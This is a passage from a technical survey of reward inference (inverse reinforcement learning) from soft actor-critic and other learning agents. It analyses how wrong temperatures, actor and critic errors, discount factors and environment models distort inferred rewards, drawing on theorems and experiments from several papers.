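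Observing the agent at a second discount factor can settle most of this. Retrained at 0.9, the agent picks R 76% of the time, so the log-odds of R fall from 1.39 to 1.15. Only the discounting of the second state's value has changed, so the drop of 0.24 is a tenth of that value, and the full value is 2.39. Subtracting log 4 for the four exits gives a reward of 1 for each exit, and the immediate reward for L is 1 higher than for R. Only a constant added to the rewards of both first actions remains undetermined, and every policy collects it.

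This calculation magnifies errors, so a mistake of 0.02 in the change in log-odds becomes one of 0.2 in the final rewards. Comparing policies from two environments with different dynamics can also help infer the reward, because a single reward then has to fit both policies, but this magnifies errors too if the environments are similar.

A normalization, such as fixing one action's reward in every state, gives a unique answer without more data. If the observer sets R and one exit to 0, every other inferred reward in the task is also 0. These rewards rank policies correctly in the original task but wrongly imply a tie at a discount factor of 0.9.

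Assuming that the reward depends only on the current state can also help, because differences between action probabilities must then come from where the actions lead, which rules out most choices of V. Assuming only that the reward depends on the state and action doesn't help, because the inversion formula already gives a reward of that form. Any such assumption is useful only if the true reward satisfies it.

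### A wrong temperature

If the observer assumes twice the true temperature, the term alpha × log π doubles. Doubling V as well makes the whole inferred reward twice the true one, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The scale still matters for some uses of the reward:

- A Bayesian prior may exclude the rescaled reward. If it allows only rewards from 0 to 4, an observer who assumes ten times the true temperature can't represent a true gap of 1 as a gap of 10.
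- Two agents can behave identically when one has ten times the rewards and ten times the temperature of the other. An observer who assumes equal temperatures would conclude that they care equally about the task.
- A developer may add the inferred reward to another one. If a task is worth 8 but the observer infers 4, a penalty of 5 for damaging the equipment would make a new agent avoid the task altogether.

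The assumed temperature also matters when one reward is fixed in advance. Suppose an agent at temperature 1 chooses between a known reward of 1 and an unknown reward of 3. An observer who assumes temperature 0.5 infers half the true gap, and so puts the unknown reward at 2. The agent should prefer a 40% chance of the larger reward, worth 1.2, to a certain reward of 1, but the observer would value that gamble at only 0.8.

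A temperature that varies between states distorts the inferred reward even when nothing is fixed. Suppose a mistake reduces the reward by 1 in state X, where the agent's temperature is 0.2, and by 2 in state Y, where the temperature is 1. The log-odds against the two mistakes are 5 and 2, so an observer who assumes a temperature of 0.5 infers losses of 2.5 and 1. The observer still knows the better action in each state, but would wrongly accept a mistake in Y to avoid one in X. In tasks with several steps, such errors can also change which policy looks best, because later losses affect earlier choices.

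### Actor error and critic error

Let e(s, a) be the logarithm of the actor's probability divided by the soft-optimal probability. Substituting the actor's probabilities into the inversion formula gives, apart from shaping:

inferred reward = true reward + alpha × e(s, a)

At temperature 0.2, an action that the actor takes half as often as it should looks 0.14 worse than it is.

Critic error shifts the inferred reward by exactly the critic's soft Bellman residual when the actor matches the softmax of its critic exactly and V is the softened maximum of the critic's values. In that case, the formula gives the critic's Q-value minus the discounted V of the next state, and the residual is the difference between this quantity and the true reward.

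The agent is therefore soft-optimal for a slightly different reward, and no amount of data from the same environment can reveal the error in the inferred reward. That error may be smaller than the critic's value errors. With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest residual of 0.01 allows value errors of up to 1, but each inferred reward is off by at most 0.01. If the reward errors all have the same sign, their discounted sum over an endless episode can still reach 1.

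Residuals are likely to be large where the critic has little data. In the earlier example of a half-trained agent, an observer with the correct temperature would infer the critic's gaps instead of the true gaps, including the reversed preference in the last state.

### Why rare actions cause the most trouble

The inversion formula depends on the logarithm of each probability, but training mostly penalizes errors in actions that the agent takes often. Halving an action's probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69 whether the action is common or rare. But a fall from 50% to 25% gives the policy a KL divergence from its target of 0.131 nats, while a fall from 1% to 0.5% gives 0.0015 nats, about 85 times less.

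The observer also has the least data on rare actions. In 1,000 visits to a state, an action with 50% probability appears about 500 times, which gives its log-probability a standard error of 0.03. An action with 1% probability appears about ten times, so the standard error is 0.31. More data reduces this sampling error but not the actor's own error.

The distortion is most extreme when the actor almost never takes a good action. An observer of the car that learned to pass an obstacle only on the right would infer that passing on the left is worse than driving straight into the obstacle. At temperature 0.2, passing on the left looks 10 worse than passing on the right, while driving into the obstacle looks only 2.5 worse.

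Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a related mistake, in which the observer is wrong about which options the agent could choose. In their example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, and a robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. They also tested small grid worlds containing lava and a goal. In one, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they took a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2, and acting on the inferred reward earned 0.666 less than acting on the reward the robot would have inferred with the correct options.

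In experiments with random sets of options, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake, but a few losses were very large. The worst type occurred when the person's set lacked the best option, and that set and the one the observer assumed each contained options missing from the other. The comparison with SAC is loose, because a Gaussian actor can choose either side of the obstacle but can't split its choices between them. But in both cases, an observer who knew about the restriction could avoid treating a missing option as a rejected one.

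### A wrong discount factor or environment model

If the agent's discount factor is gamma and the observer assumes gamma′, using the true V in the inversion formula gives:

inferred reward = true reward + (gamma − gamma′) × E[V(s′)]

If the observer ignores the agent's discounting, the error in the inferred reward grows with the value of the next state. In the L/R task, suppose an agent trained at a discount factor of 0.9 picks R 76% of the time. An observer who knows that each final action is worth 1 but assumes no discounting would infer that L is worth 1.24 more than R, when the true difference is 1. If the second state were worth 100 times as much, the error would be 100 times as large.

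A wrong model of the environment can reverse the inferred preference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with a slippery grid, where a move to the right may also drift up or down. It constructs two rewards that both average 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left on this grid, so they produce the same behavior. Without slipping, one rewards moving right and the other moving left. An observer who wrongly believed that the grid wasn't slippery couldn't tell which reward the agent had.

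### Which deviations preserve the ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate (2023) determine exactly which deviations each behavioral model tolerates. They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and an observer who finds a reward that perfectly explains the observed policy under the assumed model. The model tolerates a deviation if every such reward is equivalent to the true one. Under their strict standard, two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, and under their looser standard, they only need to have the same optimal policies.

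| Assumed model | Deviations that preserve the full ranking | Deviations that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | A wrong temperature | Any behavior that gives every action some probability and makes the actions with the highest Q* the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong temperature | No simple description |

In both temperature entries, the agent's temperature may depend on its reward. Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics under either standard, unless the environment is trivial or the possible rewards are suitably restricted.

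Soft-optimal policies can favor an action with a lower Q*, as in the L/R task with a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who assumed a softmax over ordinary Q-values would therefore get the optimal policy wrong in that task, even if SAC had trained the agent perfectly. This looks like the safer assumption because, under the looser standard, it allows for many other deviations, such as a temperature that varies between states.

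### How small deviations can cause large errors

The 2023 results establish only whether an inferred reward is equivalent to the true one, not how close it is. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper proves that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although in 2023 they had suggested that it would presumably give one.

That paper measures the difference between rewards with a STARC metric. The metric first removes shaping and any redistribution of reward between next states by choosing the smallest equivalent reward. It then scales both rewards to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward does little harm as measured by the other.

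In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the reward inferred from the trained agent is about 0.06 from the true one by this measure, even though the gap between A and C is off by 0.32. For the car, considering only left, straight ahead and right, the distance is about 0.80, and the inferred reward is closer to the opposite of the true reward than to the true reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioral model, including both softmax models, can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 when the observed policy is even slightly wrong. This is because tiny rewards barely affect behavior. An agent at temperature 1 picks A 50.5% of the time if A is worth 0.02 more than B, and 49.5% of the time if A is worth 0.02 less, so an error of one percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. Requiring larger rewards doesn't help if their size can come from shaping, which has no effect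 on behavior.

Similar theorems hold for discount factors and dynamics, where even the smallest error rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.98 can reach its destination directly or through a middle state. Adding 980 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it doesn't affect the agent's behavior, because the two changes cancel. At a discount factor of 0.99, they make the longer route worse by 10. An observer who assumes 0.99 therefore can't tell from the agent's behavior whether these changes are part of the reward. When the two discount factors are closer together, producing the same error takes larger canceling rewards, but the theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards.

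### When the reward error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. Their observer chooses the values of a few reward parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under an assumed model. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence of the agent's true policy from the assumed one at the true reward, averaged over the states the agent visits. They prove this bound:

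average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

The bound requires a single best-fitting reward and strong log-concavity. Strong log-concavity means that every action's log-probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward by at least c everywhere.

One step in their proof is doubtful because it treats data generated under the true reward as if it came from the inferred one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument still gives the bound. Moving from the true reward to the best-fitting one can improve the average log-likelihood by at most the KL divergence, because no model can have a higher average log-likelihood than the distribution that generated the data. By log-concavity, the same move improves it by at least c / 2 times the squared distance between the two rewards. This argument requires conditions only on the observer's model, not on the agent's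 policy.

The constant c can be very small for agents that are nearly deterministic. Suppose the only unknown is the gap between two actions, which lies between −2 and 2, and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats. At temperature 1, c is 0.105 and the bound limits the error to 0.44. At temperature 0.2, c is about 0.001 and the bound is 4.2, which is larger than the width of the range of possible gaps, 4.

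Log-concavity also fails in some simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example in which moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Without log-concavity, a small error in the model of the agent can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For continuous actions and a finite dataset, they construct an agent that is almost identical to the assumed model but slightly favors tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The observer's squared error then exceeds half the largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice, since it requires the agent's bias to match the dataset exactly.

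Their experiments tested whether more ordinary errors behave better:

- In three grid worlds, the observer inferred the reward for reaching a goal from simulated agents that underestimated either the chance of slipping or the discount factor. The calculation used exact state frequencies, so there was no sampling error.
- In a spacecraft landing game with continuous actions, the observer inferred the position of the landing pad. The assumed model was a SAC agent with a fixed temperature of 1. The observed agents were also trained with SAC, but either with the wrong engine power or for fewer iterations.
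- In a version with discrete actions, they trained a policy to imitate ten people, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to produce more and less accurate models.

In all three tests, smaller policy divergence went with smaller reward error, and there was no sign of small model errors causing catastrophic mistakes. But these tests have few unknowns, with only one reward parameter in the simulated tasks. The continuous landing game doesn't show how far SAC's limitations distort inference, because the assumed model and the observed agents had the same kind of squashed Gaussian actor, so any distortion common to both would cancel.

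### The cost of wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality

Chan and colleagues' warning about treating biased agents as merely noisy is based partly on exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate rewards. They scored the observer, which assumed a temperature of 0.1, by the negative log-probability it gave the true reward, so lower is better. An observer that kept a uniform prior would score log 64, or 4.16.

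An observer can do worse than the prior because assuming a low temperature makes it overconfident. If an agent picks an action that is 0.5 worse under the true reward, that choice has a probability of 0.7% under the observer's model. Under a different reward that makes the two actions tie, the probability is 50%. Each such choice shifts the log-odds by 4.3 nats away from the true reward and toward the other one, so a few of them can outweigh a reasonable prior.

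One of the biases, short-sightedness, resembles unfinished training. Chan and colleagues simulated it by stopping value iteration after a few rounds, and a tabular critic that starts from zero and trains too briefly is short-sighted in the same way. In a grid world, such an agent headed for a nearby reward because its value estimates did not yet reflect a larger one farther away. The observer inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the distant one. However, these agents were deterministic and the observer's model had no entropy bonus, so the experiment only suggests what might happen with a half-trained SAC agent.

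Knowing the type of bias helped considerably, even with the wrong parameter. An observer who knew that an agent was short-sighted but misjudged how far ahead it looked often inferred the reward better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modeling the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better than ignoring it. This suggests that, for SAC, even a rough model of a known deviation, such as a Gaussian actor's single peak, may be better than assuming an exact softmax.

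### Why the pessimistic and optimistic results agree

These results can all be true because they answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether a small deviation could cause a large error for some possible reward. Hong and colleagues bound the error for a particular agent, averaged over the states it visits.

They also measure reward error differently. When the true gap between two actions is 0.02 and the observer infers −0.02, the STARC distance is 1, the maximum, but the squared parameter error is only 0.0016. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the STARC distance but can produce a large parameter error. The STARC distance is more relevant to someone who plans to optimize the inferred reward, because scaling the reward doesn't change which policy is optimal.

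Their assumptions also differ. Hong and colleagues require a single best-fitting reward and strong log-concavity, which excludes the huge canceling rewards behind the discount example. They have a separate bound for a wrong discount factor, but it is loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a KL divergence of 500 nats.

### How far the theorems cover SAC's errors

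Automatic temperature tuning fits the 2023 theorem on maximum causal entropy well, because the theorem allows the temperature to depend on the reward, as a tuned temperature does. If training reached the soft-optimal policy for its final temperature, an observer who assumed any other constant temperature would still infer the correct ranking of policies. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose actor and critic reflect different temperatures, because those agents may not be soft-optimal at any temperature.

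Actor and critic errors fall under a more general condition that Skalse and Abate prove in the 2024 paper. The maximum causal entropy model tolerates a deviation exactly when the agent behaves like a soft-optimal agent with a nearby reward. By the inversion formula, any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so the condition depends on how far that reward is from the true one. If actor and critic error together change the reward by no more than 10% of its size, measured after removing shaping, the STARC distance stays below about 0.1. A small critic residual could meet this condition, but the error for the car with a missing peak is far too large.

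The bound in Hong and colleagues uses the KL divergence of the agent from the softmax, which SAC's actor is also trained to reduce. The bound could therefore apply to a Gaussian actor, but it can be too loose to help. In the two-action example at temperature 0.2, a divergence of 0.69 nats, like that of the car that always passes on the right, would allow an error of 35 in a gap that must lie between -2 and 2.

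The proofs by Skalse and Abate assume finitely many actions, but most SAC agents have continuous ones. The theorems also require the agent to give every action some probability, which rules out agents deployed on their mean action. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never appears as merely unlikely. The inferred reward for that action then depends on the probability the algorithm assigns to it. At temperature 0.2, lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the action look 1.38 worse, with no change in the data.

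## Rewards recovered from trained and still-training agents

A trained agent is a good test case for reward inference because its developer knows the true reward and can compare the inferred reward with it. Most of the experiments below make this comparison indirectly, by training a new agent on the inferred reward and scoring that agent on the true reward. This method detects only errors that change the new agent's behavior.

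### SAC inside adversarial IRL

Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used SAC both to train the expert and as part of the inference method. The method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from those of an imitating policy, while the imitating policy learns to fool the classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as:

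D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π is the imitating policy, and f is the estimated reward plus a learned shaping term. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train π, and Zhang and Zhou compared SAC with PPO.

Here SAC is the observer's solver, so its errors affect the behavior the observer predicts from a given reward, not the expert's behavior. For example, the expert might pass an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, while the solver's Gaussian actor always passes on the right. All the left-side passes given to the classifier then come from the expert, so the classifier keeps raising the estimated reward for passing on the left.

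The experts were SAC agents in two mazes and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The demonstrations had a standard deviation of 0.01, which suggests that the experts took their mean actions with a little added noise instead of sampling from their actors. If so, the demonstrations show which action the expert preferred but not how much precision mattered. At a temperature of 1, an observer would infer that an action 0.1 away from the preferred one is worth 50 less in every state.

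With SAC as the solver, the imitating policy learned faster and earned more reward than with PPO, across five random seeds per task. Zhang and Zhou then tested whether the inferred rewards still worked after the environment changed. In three tests they moved or added barriers in a maze, and in two they disabled or lengthened Ant's legs. They trained new agents on each reward, again with either SAC or PPO.

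The rewards inferred with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new agent. Inferring the reward with PPO and training the new agent with SAC worked best in all five tests, with returns close to those of an agent trained on the true reward. These results appear only in charts of return, without a direct measure of reward error.

### Does the entropy bonus explain the failure?

Zhang and Zhou blame SAC's entropy bonus. They assume that the expert maximizes ordinary reward and that the true reward depends only on the state. If the observer's solver adds an entropy bonus, the inferred reward has to cancel it, which gives, apart from shaping:

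inferred reward = true reward − gamma × alpha × average entropy in the next state

The next state's entropy depends on the environment, so the correction can be wrong once the environment changes. In the L/R task without discounting, an ordinary optimal agent that breaks ties at random picks L and R equally often. An observer whose solver has a temperature of 1 would lower R's reward by 1.39 to cancel the bonus for the four exits. If someone then closed three of those exits, a soft-optimal agent trained on the inferred reward would pick L 80% of the time, compared with 50% under the true reward.

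This explanation doesn't fit the experiments well. If the SAC experts were soft-optimal at the solver's temperature, their values would already include the bonus and the extra term would vanish. If the experts took their mean actions with the same noise in every state, their entropy would be the same everywhere and the extra term would be a constant, which matters only when the agent can affect the length of the episode.

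PPO also gets an entropy bonus in AIRL. The imitating policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f − log π. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so PPO already maximizes f plus entropy at a temperature of 1. SAC adds its own bonus, which raises the total temperature to 1 + alpha. For a single choice between two actions whose f values differ by 1, PPO's ideal policy picks the better action 73% of the time, and SAC's picks it 70% of the time at an alpha of 0.2.

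Other differences could have contributed. Zhang and Zhou trained PPO for 5 million steps in the mazes and 10 million on Ant before transferring its rewards, but trained SAC for 1.5 million and 3 million. The algorithm in their paper also transfers the full reward, f − log π. If π is still the old imitating policy, this reward approaches zero everywhere as imitation becomes perfect, so a better imitator would leave less reward to transfer. The experiments show that the choice of solver can matter a great deal, but not that the entropy bonus is the reason.

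Zhang and Zhou also propose a condition under which AIRL with an ordinary solver should recover a state-only reward up to a constant. The matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, minus the identity matrix, must have a rank exactly one less than the number of states. This condition can't be sufficient, because a loop of states with one action each meets it, but an agent in the loop has no choices, so its behavior fits every reward.

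### Coherent Soft Imitation Learning

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, avoid the classifier. They first fit a policy q to the expert's recorded actions by supervised learning, which is called behavioral cloning. They then invert the fitted policy to get a reward:

reward = alpha × log(q(a|s) / p(a|s))

Here p is a reference policy, such as a uniform one. This reward is the inversion formula with V set to zero, for an agent with a KL penalty for departing from p. The cloned policy is exactly optimal for this reward at temperature alpha, a property Watson and colleagues call coherence. Further reinforcement learning can improve the clone where the demonstrations gave too little guidance.

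The method treats the demonstrator as having solved the KL-regularized problem, although Watson and colleagues define the expert as maximizing ordinary reward. Such an expert may be deterministic, in which case the data don't determine how wide the clone's action distribution should be. The clone's regularization then has to set the width, which affects the size of the inferred reward. At an alpha of 0.2, missing the best action by 0.1 lowers the inferred reward by 0.1 if the clone's standard deviation is 0.1, and by 0.4 if it is 0.05.

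The inferred reward also depends on the type of distribution used to clone the agent. Suppose a soft-optimal car passes an obstacle equally often on either side, with actions at −0.5 and 0.5, and the observer clones it with a single Gaussian. Maximum likelihood puts the mean at 0, because the Gaussian has to cover both groups of actions. The inferred reward is then highest for driving straight into the obstacle, about 0.1 above the reward for passing on either side when alpha is 0.2.

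Watson and colleagues design the clone to revert to p in states far from the demonstrations, so the inferred reward there is zero for every action. Their algorithm uses a separate temperature for the later reinforcement learning. If this temperature equals alpha, the KL penalty cancels the reward on average, and the agent has no reason to prefer demonstrated states. At a lower temperature, the agent is drawn back toward the demonstrations. This helps imitation, but a state missing from the data isn't necessarily bad, since the expert may never have started near it.

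Watson and colleagues report strong imitation on high-dimensional and image-based control tasks. An agent can imitate well even if its inferred reward is wrong for actions and states the expert avoided.

### How fast the estimate improves with data

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov, 2025) studies a similar two-step estimator mathematically. The first step fits a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, with a penalty for complexity. The second applies the inversion formula and picks the V that minimizes the weighted average of the squared rewards.

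The second step usually gives a unique answer, called the least-squares reward, but this may not be the true reward. In the L/R task without discounting, the least-squares reward is zero everywhere, because potential shaping can remove the reward of 1 that both routes earn. It gives the correct ranking of policies in that task but, like the normalized reward in the previous section, would wrongly imply a tie between the routes at a discount factor of 0.9.

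The error bound has two parts. One reflects how closely the best policy in the chosen class can match the expert, and the other shrinks as the number of observations, N, grows. When a neural network fits the policy and the soft Q-values are smooth functions of a state with d dimensions, the average squared error in the reward falls at this rate, ignoring logarithmic factors:

N^(−2b / (2b + d))

Here b measures smoothness. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no estimator can do much better in the worst case. If b is 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with two state dimensions and a million times as much with 20.

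Actor error tends to produce large errors in rare actions. The average error can still be small, because it weights each action by how often the expert takes it.

The analysis assumes that the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the temperature. It also assumes that the agent has finitely many actions and follows one fixed policy, that this policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, and that the starting state soon stops mattering.

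The theorem assumes that the expert is exactly soft-optimal. A SAC agent with actor and critic error can still meet this assumption, because the inversion formula gives a reward for which its policy is soft-optimal. The estimate then converges to the reward that the agent appears to maximize, not the true one.

### Learning from a learner

An agent that is still training has no fixed policy, but the changes in its policy can themselves reveal the reward. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer a reward from two successive policies, π1 and π2. They assume that π2 results from one full step of soft policy improvement, so that it is the softmax of π1's soft Q-values. Apart from shaping, the reward is then:

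r(s, a) = alpha × log π2(a|s) + gamma × alpha × E[KL divergence of π1 from π2 in the next state]

The second term corrects for the fact that π2 responds to the value of following π1, not to the value of acting optimally.

In the earlier example of soft policy iteration on the L/R task, π1 always took the first exit, and one improvement step gave a π2 that picks L and R equally often and spreads its exits evenly. At temperature 1, an observer who took π2 for a finished policy would infer that the L route is worth 1.39 more than the R route. The correction adds log 4, or 1.39, to the reward for R, which correctly makes the two routes equal.

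Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world with a temperature of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.96. They gave the observer a uniformly random policy and its exact soft improvement. The improved policy scored 0.72, while an agent trained on the inferred reward scored almost exactly the maximum of 5.68. When they also required the reward to depend only on the state, the observer recovered the true reward up to a small constant.

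In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 sampled state-action pairs from each policy and assumed a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.3. For a learner that makes exact soft improvements, this mistake only multiplies the inferred reward by 2.3. Jacq and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs:

| Learner | Policies observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 ± 0.24 |
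| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 ± 0.61 |
| Q-learning with a softmax | 50 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 3.65 ± 0.78 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 3.95 ± 0.49 |

The first two learners are the exact, tabular procedures behind SAC and SQL. Observers of both did better than the agents they watched, but none reached 5.68. Since these learners have neither a restricted actor nor a neural critic, the test separates the effect of unfinished training from most other problems of real SAC agents.

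Jacq and colleagues also observed PPO agents on four simulated control tasks, again with an assumed temperature of 0.7. They collected 2,048 state-action pairs from each policy. Scores were scaled so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. Agents trained on the inferred reward scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the Hopper robot fell so often early in training that the observer mistook lying on the ground for a goal.

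A score above 1 means that the inferred reward led to a better policy than the learner's last one. The new agents started from a clone of that last policy and trained for another 2 million steps, so the reward only had to favor further improvement. It could have done so even if it misstated how much each action was worth.

Jacq and colleagues chose PPO partly because it keeps its policy fixed while it collects a batch of data. They note that SAC's policy can change after every action, which would make it harder to observe. SAC's actor also takes small steps toward the softmax instead of making the full improvement that the formula assumes. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B at temperature 1, and the actor starts at equal probabilities and halves the remaining distance to the target log-odds at each update. The observer would infer a gap in value of 0.5 from the first update, 0.75 from the second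 and 0.875 from the third.

### Learners that follow a gradient

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that the learner changes its policy in small steps. Its algorithm, LOGEL, treats each change in the policy parameters as a step in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, and looks for the reward that best explains these changes. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, so finding the weights is a least-squares problem.

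Suppose the learner's only parameter is the log-odds of picking A over B. The gradient of expected reward is p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the probability of A. With equal probabilities, a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, one gradient step raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.025. The observer recovers the gap by dividing this change by 0.1 × 0.25. Applying Jacq and colleagues' formula to the new log-odds at temperature 1 would instead give a gap of 0.025.

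If the observer doesn't know the learning rate, the overall scale of the reward is again uncertain. LOGEL can estimate how the learning rate varies between steps, and it estimates the policy parameters by behavioral cloning.

Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL in a grid world with five regions, with rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. They measured reward error directly, unlike most of the other experiments, as the distance between the true and inferred weights after normalizing both. When the observer knew the policy parameters and estimated the gradient accurately, LOGEL recovered the weights from a single learning step. With noisier gradient estimates, it needed several.

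They then compared LOGEL with Jacq and colleagues' method on four types of learner, using actions sampled from each. According to their charts, LOGEL recovered the reward from all four, including soft policy iteration and soft value iteration. The older method failed on a policy-gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

With PPO learners, LOGEL found a useful reward for both Reacher and Hopper, although new agents learned more slowly from it on Reacher. The older method failed again on Hopper. LOGEL had an advantage because Ramponi and colleagues gave it a short list of relevant features, which for Hopper were the distance moved and the size of the action. The older method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

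An entropy bonus would cause a problem for LOGEL that these tests don't examine in detail. In the two-action example, the gradient of reward plus alpha times entropy is:

p(1 − p) × (reward gap − alpha × log-odds)

An observer who ignored the bonus would infer the correct gap while the learner was still choosing at random, but the inferred gap would shrink as training went on. It would reach zero at the soft-optimal policy, where the learner would stop changing.

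An observer who modeled the bonus could learn the scale of the reward from the training steps, which isn't possible from finished behavior alone. Suppose the gap is 1, alpha is 0.5 and the observer knows the learning rate. From the steps, the observer can calculate that the value in the parentheses is 1 at log-odds of 0 and 0.5 at log-odds of 1. These two values determine both the gap and alpha. This requires plain gradient steps. The Adam optimizer, which is common in deep reinforcement learning, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so removes most of the information about scale.

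### Grouping data from a changing policy

Cloning each policy separately is difficult when the learner changes after every episode, because one episode contains little data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) bundle several consecutive episodes and fit one policy to each bundle. They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a small learning rate that the observer knows. A neural network then learns the reward that best explains the change from one fitted policy to the next, so the observer doesn't have to choose features.

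Larger bundles reduce sampling error but mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the average squared error of the fitted policy by:

4 × gamma × (B − 1) × ε / (1 − gamma) + 4c / (B × T) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

B is the number of episodes in a bundle, T is the length of each episode, ε is the most the policy can change between episodes, and c depends on the number of candidate policies and the required confidence. For comparison, the bound for a single episode is 2c / T.

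Bundling episodes improves the guarantee only if the policy changes extremely slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, episodes of 1,000 steps and a c of 10, the bound for a single episode is 0.02. Bundling ten episodes reduces that bound only if no action's probability changes by more than about 4.5 in a million between episodes. Bundling may still help when the policy changes faster, because the bound is for the worst case. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, although each one is an update of the last.

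The observer's network may also have a different structure from the learner's. This is a problem because the REINFORCE update describes changes in the learner's parameters, and the same change in behavior can require a very different change in another network's parameters.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested the method on simple motion-planning problems by comparing normalized maps of the true and inferred rewards, and concluded that it recovers the reward effectively. Normalizing removes differences in scale, so the maps can show which places had higher rewards for the learner but not how much higher.

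### Varying the errors separately

None of the experiments described here varies actor, critic and temperature error separately. Jacq and colleagues assumed the wrong temperature in their sampled tests but used the same value for every learner. Hong and colleagues' landing game included SAC agents whose training was stopped early, but stopping early changes the actor and the critic together.

A researcher could separate the errors in a small task with discrete actions. After training a SAC agent and solving for the soft-optimal policy exactly, they could run the same inference on three policies: the exact solution, the softmax of the trained critic, and the actor. Repeating the last inference with a different assumed temperature would add the third error. The example with actions A, B and C, where the true gaps are 0.5 and 1, would give:

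| Observed policy | Assumed temperature | Inferred gap, A over B | Inferred gap, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Softmax of the critic | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Actor | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.32 |
| Actor | 1 | 1.03 | 2.64 |

Critic error shrinks the gap between A and B. Actor error almost restores that gap but exaggerates the one between A and C, and the wrong temperature then doubles both gaps. In a task with several steps, the researcher could also train a new agent on each inferred reward, in both the original environment and an altered one, to see which errors change its behavior.
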